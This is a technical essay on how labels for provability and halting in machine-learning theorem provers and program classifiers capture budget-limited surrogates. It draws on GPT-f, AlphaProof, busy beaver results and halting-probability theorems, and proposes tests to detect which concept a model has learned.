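Researchers call this loop *expert iteration*. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) illustrates one proof step with the goal 3 + 2 = 5. The prover picks a middle term, 4 + 1, and gets two new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5.

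Suppose the search also tries 6 and 10 − 5 as middle terms. The goals from 6 are false. Those from 10 − 5 are true and easy to prove, but if the search finishes the branch through 4 + 1 first, it stops without proving them. In the finished tree, 3 + 2 = 10 − 5 and 3 + 2 = 6 are both just unproved goals.

### GPT-f: resolved or not

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, learned from a Metamath library of about 38,000 proofs based on ZFC. In its standard setting, the search works on at most 128 goals and samples 32 tactics for each, so no proof it finds has more than 128 steps. Polu and Sutskever labeled a goal P if the search resolved it and N if it did not, and trained the model to predict the label. A goal's score is its predicted probability of P multiplied by those of the other goals created by the same tactic, because the proof needs all of them.

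Polu and Sutskever call the probability of P a "provability function". The name is too strong, because N covers both goals that have no proof and provable goals that the search didn't resolve, such as 3 + 2 = 10 − 5. The target is closer to "resolved by this prover within this budget". Two rules in their procedure remove some of the false N labels. A goal is labeled P if one search resolves it, even if another doesn't, and goals from the library's own proofs are labeled P even if GPT-f never proved them.

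After two rounds of training, the 700-million-parameter model with a value function proved 47.2 per cent of about 1,000 held-out theorems, compared with 43.2 per cent for a version that learned from the new proofs but had no value function. Results on the same theorems also show a large gap between "resolved" and "provable". With searches twice as long as usual, the better model proved 42.9 per cent in two attempts per theorem and 56.5 per cent in 32. All these theorems are provable, since they have proofs in the library, but more than an eighth of them changed from "not found" to "found" with the extra attempts.

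### Proof size, with a bucket for "infinite"

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) moved to Lean and had the model predict the number of tactics in a goal's proof. The sizes were divided into 11 buckets. Bucket 10 holds the shortest proofs, buckets 9 down to 2 hold longer ones of fewer than 20 tactics, and bucket 1 holds proofs of more than 20. Bucket 0 stands for "infinite" size and holds every goal that the search visited but did not prove. If several searches proved the same goal, the shortest proof determined its bucket.

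Polu and colleagues acknowledge that bucket 0 includes provable goals that the search set aside. The label "infinite" is false for those goals, though it would be reasonable for a goal with no proof of any length. They used only searches that ended with a proof of the original statement, so the false labels are on goals that a successful search left open. A statement on which every search failed has no label.

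To score a goal, the prover averages the bucket numbers, weighted by their predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A goal that certainly has a proof, but whose shortest proof takes more than 20 tactics, scores 0.1. A goal that is equally likely to fall into the bucket for the shortest proofs or the "infinite" bucket scores 0.5. A search that has little time should try the second goal first, but the score is a poor measure of provability because it ranks a goal that is certain to have a proof below one with only an even chance of being proved. The predicted probability of bucket 0, the "infinite" bucket, would be a better guide to provability, though it estimates only whether the search will leave the goal unproved.

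In single attempts, the prover solved 56.3 per cent of held-out library statements when predicting size, slightly more than the 55.6 per cent it solved when predicting P or N. Further training changed the labels. Between the first and ninth rounds, the number of training statements with a proof rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average proof length fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0, although the statements and the theory stayed the same. A size label therefore gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, and this limit falls as the prover improves.

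### AlphaProof: the length of the proofs it finds

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so a shorter proof has a higher total. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts. If one new goal takes three more tactics and another takes seven, the value after the split is −7, whereas counting every tactic would give −10. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

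So the value measures a proof's depth, not its size. A proof with fifty branches, each seven tactics long, has the same value as a proof with one such branch, although it is about fifty times as long. During the search, AlphaProof converts a predicted distance of n tactics into g^(n − 1), with g below 1, so more distant proofs count for less, just as later halts do under discounted reward.

AlphaProof learns nothing from failed attempts, because its training procedure filters them out. Every goal in the value function's training data comes from a finished proof, so the value function learns to predict the depth of the proof that the system found, given that it found one. This avoids the false labels of an "infinite" bucket, but it leaves the training data with no examples of goals without a proof. The value function still outputs a number for such goals, and its training doesn't determine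 what that number should be.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) is an open prover built on the same design. Its training target is minus the depth of the proof below the current goal. It too trains only on successful proofs, but it first removes unnecessary tactics from them. In one training run, this simplified 59 per cent of the proofs longer than one tactic. Removing these tactics brings the labels closer to the length of the shortest proof, but does not guarantee that they match it.

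### Success rates and moving limits

According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the usual reward in theorem proving is binary, for success or failure on a completed proof. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) defines the *success rate* of a prover on a theorem as the probability that the prover generates a correct proof of it. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is the success rate, so a model that learns to predict the reward is estimating a quantity that depends on the prover as well as the theorem.

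The label a theorem gets can depend on how many attempts the prover makes. If a prover succeeds with probability s in each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.001, that is 1.6 per cent for 16 attempts and 99.3 per cent for 5,000. A labeler would almost always record such a theorem as unproved with a budget of 16 attempts and as proved with a budget of 5,000.

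Some systems, such as *Self-play Theorem Prover* (STP) by Dong and Ma, generate their own statements and aim for the limit of what the prover can prove. *Bourbaki* (2025) explains that one part of STP proposes conjectures just beyond the prover's current ability, and the other tries to prove them and learns from its successes. Which conjectures are "just beyond" that ability changes as the prover improves, so if the data is reused to teach provability, "not proved" is likely to mean different things in early and late rounds. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics and that the shifting data can make training unstable.

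### What attempts at disproof repair

To train AlphaProof, a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, the translation process produced a correct version 60 per cent of the time, so the collection must contain many mistranslations, some of them false. A prover that only looked for proofs would fail both on false statements and on theorems that were too hard for it.

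AlphaProof therefore tries at random either to prove or to disprove the statement on each attempt. To disprove it, AlphaProof negates the whole statement and searches for a proof of the negation. The negation of "every n has property P" is "some n lacks property P", so a single counterexample is enough. After repeated failures on a statement, AlphaProof gives later attempts a larger budget, up to a cap, but is also less likely to pick that statement again.

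Suppose a labeler has 1,000 statements and wants to teach a model which of them are provable in a consistent theory T.

| Statements | Number | Only proofs sought, failure labeled "no" | Proofs and disproofs sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable, proof within budget | 480 | yes | yes |
| Provable, proof beyond budget | 70 | no (false label) | missing |
| Refutable, disproof within budget | 390 | no | no |
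| Refutable, disproof beyond budget | 50 | no | missing |
| Neither provable nor refutable | 10 | no | missing |

If the labeler searches only for proofs, 70 of its 520 "no" labels are wrong. Searching for disproofs as well removes all 70 wrong labels and leaves 390 "no" labels that are each certified by a disproof, so a model can't do well by answering "yes" to everything.

Searching for disproofs as well as proofs leaves 130 statements unlabelled, and more than one concept fits the other 870 labels perfectly. These include "has a proof within the budget", "has no disproof within the budget" and the intended concept, "provable in T". On the 130 unlabelled statements, "has a proof within the budget" always gives "no", which is wrong for 70 of them, and "has no disproof within the budget" always gives "yes", which is wrong for 60. With disproofs included, the labels no longer favour one particular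 surrogate, but they still give the model no reason to prefer the intended concept.

A search can miss far more refutations on some problems than on others, as AlphaProof's work on the 2024 IMO shows. Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had a language model suggest hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It refuted 99 per cent of the wrong answers to problem 1, 98 per cent for problem 2, and 7 per cent for problem 6. Treating every unrefuted answer as correct would have worked fairly well for problems 1 and 2 but very badly for problem 6.

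The surviving wrong answers to problem 6 could have been refuted with more computation. AlphaProof later proved the right answer, after two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem. Since the problem has only one right answer, that proof also refutes all the others. More computation also lets AlphaProof prove more problems. On a collection of 258 past IMO problems that experts had translated into Lean, it proved 33.2 per cent with two minutes per problem on one of Google's machine-learning chips, and 58.3 per cent with the equivalent of 500 days.

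A larger budget won't settle the ten statements that T neither proves nor refutes. If T contains a little arithmetic, the labeler also has no general method for telling them apart from the other 120. A procedure that listed every statement T leaves open would make provability in T decidable, just as a list of all the programs that never halt would make halting decidable. A stronger theory can settle particular cases.

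AlphaProof records which statements it has proved or disproved and uses this record to choose which statement to attempt next. It does not train its value function on these verdicts. When it disproves a statement, it adds the disproof to the training data as an ordinary proof of the negation, with the proof's depth as the target. Someone who wants a classifier for provability would have to train it on the record, because the value function's targets never mark a statement as disproved.

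### Provable is not true, and unproved is not false

A machine-checked proof is strong evidence that a statement is true, but the strength of that evidence depends on the checker, the axioms and the wording of the statement. Kripner and Straka found that an interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof and verified it separately. AlphaProof's search temporarily uses extra axioms as placeholders, and with them it could "prove" anything, so its final check also confirms that a proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

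The wording is harder to check by machine. Hubert and colleagues corrected errors in miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems in formal language, and found that some statements had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a statement is provable and true as written, but its proof gives no information about the intended problem. If a trainer labels the original problem in ordinary language "true", the label may be false even though nothing is wrong with the checker, the axioms or the proof.

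Treating "not proved" as "false" is a mistake even when the labeler has a certificate that no proof exists. Zenil (2012), in *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, used a theorem prover to test which of 161 equations follow from each of many small sets of axioms. The prover returns "true" if the equation follows and "false" if it can show that it doesn't. Otherwise, it leaves the question unevaluated. It settled 97,727 cases, 91 per cent of them in one step.

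The prover's "false" correctly labels equations that can't be proved from the given axioms. Zenil elsewhere describes these as equations whose negation is a theorem, which is a much stronger claim and an incorrect one. For example, the usual axioms for a group (a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication) imply neither xy = yx nor its negation, because some groups obey this law and others violate it. In fact, no set of equations can refute another equation, since every equation holds in a structure with just one element.

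### Why proof length depends on the theory

A label such as "has a proof of at most a million symbols" is incomplete until one adds "in T". Consider this statement about Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's methods allow one to write as a statement about whole numbers:

"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than 10^100 symbols."

Suppose the statement had such a proof. Checking that proof step by step would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that it exists, which would refute the statement. Peano arithmetic would then prove and refute the same statement, so it would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement has no proof shorter than 10^100 symbols and is therefore true. It does have a longer proof, which goes through every text shorter than 10^100 symbols and verifies that none of them proves the statement.

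If we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof in the new theory, and written out in full it is far shorter than 10^100 symbols. The statement is true regardless of which axioms we use, and it is provable in both theories, but the answer to "does it have a short proof?" changes from no to yes.

Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, shows that this is a general phenomenon. In a modern form, it applies to any consistent theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If T cannot prove a statement A, then for every computable function f, T has a theorem whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof when A is added as an axiom. For example, if f(n) is 2^n, some theorem whose shortest proof with A as an axiom has at least 1,000 symbols needs more than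 2^1,000 symbols without it.

The reason is again undecidability. Suppose the theorem failed for some f, which we can take to be increasing. Once A is an axiom, "A or B" has an easy proof for any statement B, and we can compute a limit on the proof's length from the length of B. If T also proves "A or B", applying f to that limit would give a limit on the length of its shortest proof in T. We could then check every text up to the second limit and so decide whether T proves "A or B". But T proves "A or B" exactly when T with the axiom "not A" proves B. This extended theory is consistent, because T does not prove A, and it contains Robinson arithmetic, so no procedure can decide what it proves.

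The theorem requires an A that T cannot prove. Adding a statement that T already proves shortens proofs by at most a fixed amount, because one can write its proof once at the start and reuse the result. That fixed amount can still matter a lot to a labeler with a small step limit. Polu and Sutskever generated Metamath proofs of simple sums and found that adding two 3-digit numbers took 19 steps on average, while adding two 18-digit numbers took 94. Higher-level proof assistants such as Lean usually need one tactic for either. A labeler with a limit of 20 steps would therefore label the longer sums "not proved" in Metamath and "proved" in Lean.

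Additions to a library can also shorten later proofs. AlphaProof's developers, for example, added about 100 elementary theorems and several new tactics to Lean's mathematical library. Anyone who stores labels of this kind should record the axioms, the library version, the unit of length and the budget.

### Where short proofs are what the designer wants

When guiding a search, it is more useful to know that the prover can probably finish a goal soon than to know that the goal is provable. A prover that can take only a hundred steps can't prove a goal whose shortest proof has a trillion. Even an N on a provable goal may be useful if the prover would otherwise waste its remaining budget there. Some users also want short proofs for their own sake. GPT-f found shorter proofs of 23 theorems in the Metamath library, and the library's maintainers accepted them.

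The score is misleading when someone treats it as a measure of something else, such as how likely an open conjecture is to be provable. If open conjectures were ranked by this score, those whose proofs would be long or unusual would land near the bottom, together with false ones.

A bias towards short proofs can also hurt the search. If a goal gets a low score, the search avoids it, the goal stays unproved, and the next round of training labels it N or "infinite" again. Giving priority to positive labels, as GPT-f does, corrects the mistake only if some search eventually proves the goal. AlphaProof and NanoProof avoid this loop in the value function by leaving failed searches out of its training data. But both attempt a statement less often after repeated failures, so the theorems from which they could learn most about long proofs are among those they try least.

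## Estimating how often the surrogate is wrong

The surrogate's error rate depends on which programs are counted. In the invented example of 1,000 programs, the surrogate "halts within t steps" is wrong on all 30 slow halters, which make up 3 per cent of all programs, 4.8 per cent of the 630 that halt, and 7.5 per cent of the 400 that time out. Someone who consults a model only after a program has timed out needs the last figure.

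Average accuracy is a poor guide to all of these rates. A model that scores 96 per cent on the 1,000 programs may have learned halting and made 40 scattered mistakes, or it may have learned the surrogate and made 10 mistakes besides the 30 slow halters. If one program in a million is a slow halter, a test set of 10,000 will probably contain none, in which case the score can't be used to determine which concept the model learned.

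A more direct method is to check a random sample of the timeouts. Suppose the labeler picks 100 of the 400, runs them a thousand times longer, and tries to prove that those still running never halt. If 6 halt, 85 are proved never to halt, and 9 stay unresolved, then between 6 and 15 per cent of the sample are slow halters. That scales to between 24 and 60 of the original 1,000 programs, before allowing for sampling error. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty from the unresolved cases. To reduce that, the labeler needs longer runs, more proofs, or some reason to think that programs that have run this long rarely halt.

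### A cut-off computed from a prior

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay show how to compute, for any whole number k, a cut-off time T such that an N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 2^-k of ever halting. With k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

This probability cannot be a share of programs, because the theorem would then contradict the undecidability of halting. There are 2^N programs of N bits, so a share smaller than 2^-N is less than one program, and therefore none. If no program halted after some computable time T, then T would cover every halting program, and no computable time limit does that.

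The probability is instead over pairs of a program and a time. One draws an N-bit program uniformly at random and, independently, a time from a *prior*, a probability distribution over running times fixed in advance. Calude and Stay assume that the prior is computable and that, for every k, one can compute a time T such that the times later than T have total probability below 2^-k. A pair counts towards the error only if the drawn time is later than T and the program halts exactly then. Drawing such a pair can't be more probable than drawing a time later than T, so the bound of 2^-k follows from the prior alone, without any fact about how long programs run.

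Calude and Stay's toy example has eight three-bit programs. Two halt at step 1, four halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. After five steps, six are still running, and four of those six will halt. Under a prior that gives step i the probability 2^-i, all times after step 5 together have probability 1/32. The theorem's method therefore puts the chance of later halting at no more than about 3 per cent, although two thirds of the programs that timed out will halt.

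The prior amounts to a belief that long running times are rare. Calude and Stay defend it by proving that, beyond roughly 2^(2N) steps, the times at which an N-bit program can stop become vanishingly sparse among all times. If a program p halts, a slightly longer program can run p, count its steps and print the count. The halting time of p therefore has a short description, while most large numbers have no such description.

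That supports the prior less than it may seem to, because a program needs only one time at which to stop. The number 10^100 is exceptional because its description is so short, and the loop to 10^100 stops at a time that is just as easy to describe. The cut-off is also impractical for interesting programs. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and its cut-off, 2^(2N), is more than 10^2,000 steps. They add that the result depends on the machine, since a designer can make the cut-off artificially small by encoding the program for one conjecture as a single bit.

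### Cut-offs built from running times

In *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, Calude and Dumitrescu (2018) build the distribution from the running times of programs instead of assuming one. They number the programs 1, 2, 3, ... and give program x the weight 2^-x / t if it halts after exactly t steps, and no weight if it never halts. Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities, and the cut-off is the time by which programs with a combined probability of at least 1 − ε have halted.

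Their algorithm runs a program up to the cut-off. If the program halts, the answer is certain. Otherwise, the algorithm outputs "never halts" and a bound on the probability of error. It is an *anytime* algorithm, meaning a user can let it keep running to get a better answer, because either the program halts or the bound shrinks.

A labeler can't use ε as the surrogate's error rate on a training set. The factor 2^-x puts nearly all the weight on the first few dozen programs, and dividing by t reduces the weight of slow halters. Also, ε is a share of the halting programs, not of the timeouts. Suppose 950 of 1,000 equally weighted programs halt, 4 per cent of them after the cut-off. The timeouts are then 38 slow halters and 50 programs that never halt, so 43 per cent of the "never halts" answers are wrong even though ε is 0.04.

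Lemus, Acuña and colleagues (2021), in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, apply a later, statistical version of the method, which gives every sampled program equal weight. It takes a random sample of halting programs and uses their longest running time as the cut-off. The sample must contain at least

ln(1/δ) / (2λ²)

programs, where λ is the tolerated error in the estimated share of halting programs that finish by a given time, and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger error. With λ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 13,815,511 programs.

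They drew their sample from the 123 million shortest programs in IMP, a small textbook language. They ran randomly chosen programs for up to 10,000 steps and kept those that halted. None of the 13.8 million programs they kept took more than 9 steps. For this source, a time limit of 10 steps therefore gives almost the same labels as a limit of 10,000. The sample excludes programs that halt after more than 10,000 steps, so they can't use it to estimate how common those programs are. This may matter little for programs of at most nine symbols, but it would matter a great deal for a source whose programs can have larger loop bounds.

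### Machines on which almost every program is easy

Another question about the gap is whether the share of difficult cases disappears as program size grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that it does for one common kind of Turing machine. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. It is always in one of n states, and for each state and symbol, its program specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The tape has a left end, where the head starts, and if the head moves off that end, the computation ends without counting as a halt.

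Their algorithm runs an n-state program for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the program halts or the head falls off the tape before any state repeats, and the share of programs it answers for tends to 1 as n grows. In a random program with many states, the first steps nearly always lead to new states, whose instructions are equally likely to move the head left or right. The head therefore follows a random walk, falling off at the first step with probability 1/2, by the third with probability 5/8, and eventually with probability 1.

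The theorem is correct but offers little help with programs that halt slowly, since almost all the programs it covers crash almost immediately. A surrogate with a time limit of n steps would get those programs right too. The argument also fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head has no end to fall off. For such machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov can identify only a smaller easy set, the about 13.5 per cent of programs that contain no instruction to halt and so never do.

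Valmari (2014), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, surveys results of this type and describes some as "anomalies stealing the result". He imagines a language, SpaciousC++, in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text is blank. SpaciousC++ can express anything C++ can, yet a test that checks only for blanks decides halting for nearly every long program.

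In other languages, the share of hard cases does not vanish. One such case is when every program has many equivalents, meaning that for each program q, at least some fixed share of all sufficiently long programs halts on the same inputs as q. The diagonal argument turns any tester D that always answers yes or no into a program q that reads a program's text and does the opposite of what D predicts for that program. D is then wrong about every program that halts on the same inputs as q, and these make up at least a fixed share of all sufficiently long programs.

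The share may differ from one tester to the next. Valmari also shows that a single positive constant works for every tester if the language lets a program carry raw data, packed as densely as possible, at the end of its text. Each tester then fails on at least that share of all programs up to any sufficiently large size, counting "I don't know" answers as failures. Real languages such as C++ don't pack data this densely, and it is hard to establish whether C++ meets even the weaker condition about equivalents.

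These results are compatible because each measures a share of something different.

| Work | What one draws at random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calude and Stay | A program, and separately a time from a prior | Pairs that halt after a computable cut-off have low probability |
| Calude and Dumitrescu | A halting program, with slow ones given less weight | Programs after the cut-off carry at most ε of the weight |
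| Hamkins and Miasnikov | An n-state program for a one-way tape | The share of hard programs tends to 0 |
| Valmari, for dense data | A program up to a given size | The share of hard programs stays above a constant |

The answer can depend on the choice of language alone. Universal functions are the mathematical counterpart of general-purpose languages. The computer scientist Damien Desfontaines reports that halting is decidable on almost all inputs for infinitely many of these functions, and that this is not true for infinitely many others. None of the four measures covers programs written by people or by a language model, so a trainer who uses such programs still has to sample the timeouts.

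### Small Turing machines: a source with known answers

For a few sources, mathematicians have settled every case. The *busy beaver function* S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes when started on a tape of zeros that is infinite in both directions. An n-state machine that runs for more than S(n) steps from this start never halts, so anyone who knew S(n) could decide halting for all n-state machines. No program can compute S(n) for every n. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

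Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870. To avoid checking trillions of near-duplicates, they build machines one instruction at a time. They run a partial machine until it needs an instruction it doesn't have, which counts as halting. Then they try every way of supplying that instruction. For two states, this leaves 61 machines, of which 19 halt and 42 don't.

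Those 61 are few enough to work through by hand. One halts at step 1, two at step 2, four at step 3, five at step 4, two at step 5 and five at step 6. The surrogate's error for every time limit can be calculated from these counts.

| Time limit (steps) | Timeouts | Slow halters | Share of all 61 machines | Share of timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 12 | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 49 | 7 | 11% | 14% |
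| 5 | 47 | 5 | 8% | 11% |
| 6 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Even in this small census, extrapolating from earlier halts can underestimate how many machines have yet to halt. Only two machines halt at step 5, but five more halt at step 6.

Of the 181,385,789 five-state machines to decide, 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 never do. Blanchard and colleagues first ran machines up to fixed step limits while looking for loops, and raised the limits in later passes. Only 183 of the halting machines were still running at the highest limit. If a labeler used that limit, the surrogate would be wrong on about one machine in a million and one timeout in 727,000.

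At a limit of 10 million steps, at least two slow halters remain. One is the record holder, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. *Busy Beaver Machines and the Observant Otter Heuristic* (Harland, 2016) describes another, which halts after 11,798,826 steps. At a limit of 47,176,870 steps, none remain. A model that had learned "halts within the highest loop-search limit" would score 99.9999 per cent on the full set but get all 183 slow halters wrong. A model that always answered "never halts" would score 73 per cent.

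In 2022, volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, took only the five-state machines that start by writing a 1 and ran each for up to 47,176,870 steps. They chose that limit because it was the longest known halting run. 88,664,064 machines timed out. We now know that "does not halt" is the correct label for all of them, but the volunteers couldn't know that then. In 1990, the busy beaver researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the record final.

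The 2024 proof runs entirely inside the proof assistant Coq, which checks both the list of machines and the argument for each. General methods settled most of the non-halting machines by finding certificates, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps. The surrogate labels it correctly, but no feasible run would be long enough to reach that pattern.

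### Six states, and the machines nobody has settled

For six-state Turing machines, no practical time limit removes the gap between "halts quickly" and "halts". The current record holder halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, where 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Detecting such halts requires an *acceleration*, a rule that replaces a long stretch of steps with one calculation.

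Blanchard and colleagues put the number of six-state machines at about 33 billion, with about 1,214 unsettled. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number unsettled had fallen to 1,094 by August 2026. That is about one machine in 30 million, but some of the unsettled machines may be beyond current mathematics.

The best-known is Antihydra. After 11 steps, its tape encodes two numbers, 0 and 4, and from then on it repeatedly applies one rule. If the second number is even, the first goes up by 2. If the second is odd, the first goes down by 1, or the machine halts if the first is already 0. Either way, the second number grows by about half. The machine therefore halts if the odd values ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one, and nobody has proved that they never do. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, an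 unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd.

Each application of the rule takes about 2.25 times as many machine steps as the one before. A run of a million steps covers only 12 applications, and a run of a trillion covers about 30. A labeler who multiplies the time limit by a million learns very little more about Antihydra. If odd and even numbers came up like coin tosses, the chance that Antihydra will ever halt, given how far people have already simulated it, would be about 10^-224,394,395.

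"Does not halt" is thus very probably the right label for Antihydra, though there is no certificate. The same kind of estimate is less decisive for other unsettled machines. Blanchard and colleagues mention a six-state machine with about a 40% chance of halting, and a machine with three states and three symbols that should halt with probability 1, though nobody has proved that it does. They warn that some of these models predict certain halting for machines that provably never halt.

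In October 2026, Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI system that looks for accelerations in unsettled machines. It simulates a machine and compresses the tape into repeated blocks. A Gemini language model then proposes rules for how the blocks change, tests them against further simulation and drafts a proof, which another agent formalizes in Lean.

The system found and proved rules that exactly describe the whole run of each of 11 six-state machines with no earlier documented analysis. Each of these machines halts if and only if its Collatz-like rule reaches a certain configuration. The system also found new rules or formal proofs for 15 machines that people had already studied.

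None of the eleven results settles whether its machine halts, so they provide no new labels. They do allow much longer simulations and turn a question about a machine into one about arithmetic. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the eleven machines "Cryptids", the busy beaver community's name for machines whose halting depends on a hard open problem. They acknowledge that their definition is broader than the community's, which also requires that people consider the problem genuinely difficult.

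### When the inputs are not a random sample

An error rate of one in a million holds only for machines drawn at random from the same list. The five-state figures show how much the rate can change when the machines are selected in other ways, even when nobody is trying to fool the model. In the table, the surrogate is fixed at the highest loop-search limit, and only the set of machines changes.

| Five-state machines | Number | Slow halters | Surrogate's error |
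|---|---|---|---|
| All machines | 181,385,789 | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Those that the loop search leaves undecided | 6,011,979 | 183 | 0.003% |
| Those that all the general proof methods also leave undecided | 220 | 183 | 83% |

A researcher who removes the easy cases and asks a model about the rest makes this kind of selection. The surrogate's error rate rises more than 800,000-fold, because the general methods remove nearly all the machines that never halt and none of the machines that halt slowly. Someone searching for record-breaking machines selects even more strongly. If they used the surrogate as a filter, they would discard every machine that could set a record above the time limit.

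The error rate can also depend on what the programs are for. A rate measured on random programs would have been badly wrong for the contest solutions that Zheng and colleagues reran, because many of the solutions that timed out were slow but did halt.

An adversary can do better by writing slow halters instead of selecting them. If the time limit is a million steps, a loop to ten million is a slow halter, and its text is one digit longer than that of a loop to one million. An adversary who doesn't know the limit can write a bound with a hundred digits. The adversary can also turn a whole test set of halting programs into slow halters by starting each with one extra line, a counting loop long enough to delay halting past the limit, and a model that has learned the surrogate will get every one wrong.

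## Testing a trained model by its answers

"Halts" and "halts within t steps" differ only on programs that halt after more than t steps, so a test of which concept a model has learned has to include such programs. The model might also get these programs wrong because they are hard to reason about, so the test has to compare programs that are equally hard but run for different lengths of time.

In the examples here, each program has fixed starting values, integers can grow without limit, and the labeler stopped every run after a million steps.

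### Crossing running time with difficulty

One way to hold difficulty constant is to keep the *ranking function* the same. A ranking function is a quantity, computed from a program's variables, that shrinks on every pass through a loop and cannot shrink forever, so finding one proves that the loop ends. For a loop that counts from 0 to N, N minus the current count is a ranking function. It proves that the loop ends whether N is 100 or 10^100.

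Other loops need a more complicated argument. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a loop that runs as long as x is positive. Each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If y starts far below zero, x grows for a long time, but once y is positive, x shrinks on every pass until the loop ends. The paper shows that no expression of the form ax + by + c is a ranking function for this loop. A pair of quantities works instead, because −y shrinks until it is negative, and from then on x shrinks. If x starts at 1, the loop takes 200,002 passes when y starts at −100,000, and about 2 × 10^100 passes when y starts at −10^100.

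Each loop also needs a twin that never halts. For a loop that adds 2 until it reaches an even target, the twin has an odd target. For the loop with x and y, the twin adds y to x instead of subtracting it once y is positive. The percentages in the table are invented and show how often three kinds of model would answer correctly.

| Program | Running time | Argument | Learned the surrogate | Reasons weakly | Succeeds |
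|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 until the counter is 400,000 | Below limit | Easy | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Add 2 until the counter is 10^100 | Above limit | Easy | 4% | 95% | 98% |
| x and y, from y = −100,000 | Below limit | Harder | 90% | 60% | 92% |
| x and y, from y = −10^100 | Above limit | Harder | 4% | 60% | 92% |
| Twins of the "add 2" loops | Never halts | Easy | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Twins of the x and y loops | Never halts | Harder | 93% | 60% | 92% |

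If the model has learned the surrogate, its accuracy drops sharply when the run passes the limit, even where the argument is easy. If it is weak at reasoning, its accuracy falls when the argument is harder and hardly changes with running time. A real model may have both faults, so a tester should report the two differences separately. A model that always answers "halts" would score 100 per cent on the top four rows and 0 on the twins.

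The harder program below the limit should run too long for the model to trace but short enough for the labeler to have finished running it, as a loop of 200,002 passes does. If the loop has only 20 passes, a model that can trace them on paper doesn't need a ranking function to judge it.

With 100 programs in each cell, an accuracy near 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 points, so a 10-point difference between two cells is a little over twice the standard error of that difference. This assumes the programs are independent. Variants of the same loop are not, so many different loops with a few variants each make a better test than 100 variants of one loop.

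### Sweeping one loop bound across the limit

After the crossed design has tested whether running time affects the model's answers, a sweep can show where the effect begins. The tester changes a single loop bound from 10 to 10^12 or beyond, keeps the rest of the code fixed, and records how often the model answers "halts" at each value. If each pass takes two steps, a loop with a bound of 500,000 reaches the labeler's limit of a million steps. A model that has learned "halts quickly" should answer "halts" much less often near that bound. The drop will probably be gradual, since a model can only estimate the number of steps from the text. A model that has learned "halts" should give the same answer at every bound.

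A drop could also have other causes, and its position helps to tell them apart. A model that judges loops by tracing them may start to fail after a few hundred passes, far below the labeler's limit. Letting the model reason for longer should move that drop to higher bounds, whereas a drop caused by a learned time limit should stay roughly where it is.

The tester can also slow each pass by adding eight instructions that do nothing. Each pass then takes ten steps instead of two, so the loop reaches the limit at a bound of 100,000. If the drop moves from about 500,000 to about 100,000, the model is responding to the number of steps. If it stays at 500,000, the model is responding to the size of the number in the text.

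Someone who controls the training can also train two copies of the model on the same programs, using labels based on a limit of 10,000 steps for the first and 1,000,000 for the second. If the drop occurs at 100 times as many steps in the second copy, it almost certainly comes from the labels.

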